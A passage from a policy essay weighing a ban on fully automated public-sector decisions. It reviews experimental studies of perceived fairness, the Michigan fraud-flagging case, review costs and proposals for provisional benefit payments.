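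A larger experiment makes it harder to use such ratings to judge a ban. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, described police deployment, school admissions and the placement of refugees to 1,598 American online workers. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the highest rating, 5.20, to officials who always did their own analysis alongside the algorithm's. They rated officials without an algorithm 4.89 and an algorithm without officials 4.64.

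In the fourth version, an official had the final say but usually relied on the algorithm alone. Participants knew this, but their average fairness rating of 4.84 was not significantly different from the rating for the purely human procedure. An agency that measured only perceived fairness could therefore conclude that near-token review was good enough.

Better reasons may improve people's opinion of a decision more than a human signature does. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about decisions such as refusing a child a daycare place. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons, participants rated the human decision more than half a point fairer on a seven-point scale. When the letters explained the outcome in the individual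 case, the gap averaged about 0.2 points across the three kinds of decision, though it was somewhat larger for daycare places.

In their figures, an automated decision with individual reasons scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision without reasons.

These participants were judging other people's cases, and people who depend on benefits may judge differently. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many more wrongful refusals they would accept from AI in return for a faster decision. On average, for each week saved, Americans accepted an increase of 2.4 percentage points in the rate of wrongful refusals, and the British sample accepted an increase of 5 points.

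Dong and colleagues found that benefit claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide. People who did not claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness, even when they were paid for accurate guesses. A government that surveyed the general public could therefore misjudge what claimants want. The researchers also told some British participants that claimants could appeal to a human. Those participants believed this, but their preferences did not change significantly. Supporters of review on request therefore can't assume that the promise of an appeal will reassure people.

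In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a mock self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. Human involvement had no significant effect on their ratings, which is unsurprising with so few people split between three versions. In interviews, however, participants wanted more than symbolic oversight. They also wanted a conversation before the decision to explain their circumstances, and another afterwards to help them appeal. A ban that only required someone to approve the result would provide neither conversation.

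The dignity argument for a ban doesn't depend on these ratings, because if the state wrongs people by letting a machine judge them, it wrongs them even when they are satisfied. Someone might accept a refusal calmly because they believe an official thought about it, when the official only spent two minutes confirming the machine's decision. People who care about dignity would object to that more strongly than to an openly automated refusal, because the state would also have misled the person.

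One result does fit the argument. Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study rated the machine-only procedure as less fair even after the researchers controlled for how accurate participants thought it was. People therefore seem to object to something other than mistakes. A survey can't show whether they are right to object, because that is a moral question.

### Slower decisions, and fewer of them

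Supporters of a ban can object that the staffing example treats the million decisions as fixed. Agencies choose how often to check people, whom to investigate and how many rules to apply. If an official must consider each decision, the agency has to ask whether it needs to make so many. Suppose the million decisions come from reassessing about 83,000 people every month. If the agency reassessed them once a year instead, nine officials could give each case ten minutes.

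This argument is strongest when the state starts the case, for example by accusing someone of fraud, cutting a benefit or reclaiming money. In Michigan, a computer flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in about 22 months. Having an official spend an hour on each would have required 18 full-time staff throughout that period. With fewer staff, the agency would have had to pick the accusations with the best evidence and drop the rest. Most of the findings the state later re-examined were false, so fewer accusations would have been a clear improvement.

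The agency also rightly bears the expense of delay in such cases, because Ana keeps receiving her benefit while an official considers whether to stop it. Yet existing rules seldom treat these cases separately. The Finnish transport agency Traficom, for example, automates decisions both in cases it starts and in cases customers start, provided they don't need case-by-case consideration.

Supporters of a ban can also question whether proper review is unaffordable. At the Finnish rate, ten minutes of an official's time costs about €6. If Ana is entitled to €300 a month, a wrongful refusal costs her €3,600 over a year. An agency that does not spend €6 on review before refusing her has made a political choice, and a ban would force parliament to defend it openly. But the same money would do more for claimants if officials spent it reviewing refusals rather than undisputed grants.

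The argument for slower decisions is weakest for new applications. The agency can't control how many people lose income in a recession, and each of them needs an answer before the rent is due. Supporters could meet this objection by requiring provisional payments if no official has decided within, say, four weeks. The agency, rather than people like Ana, would then bear the cost of its delays.
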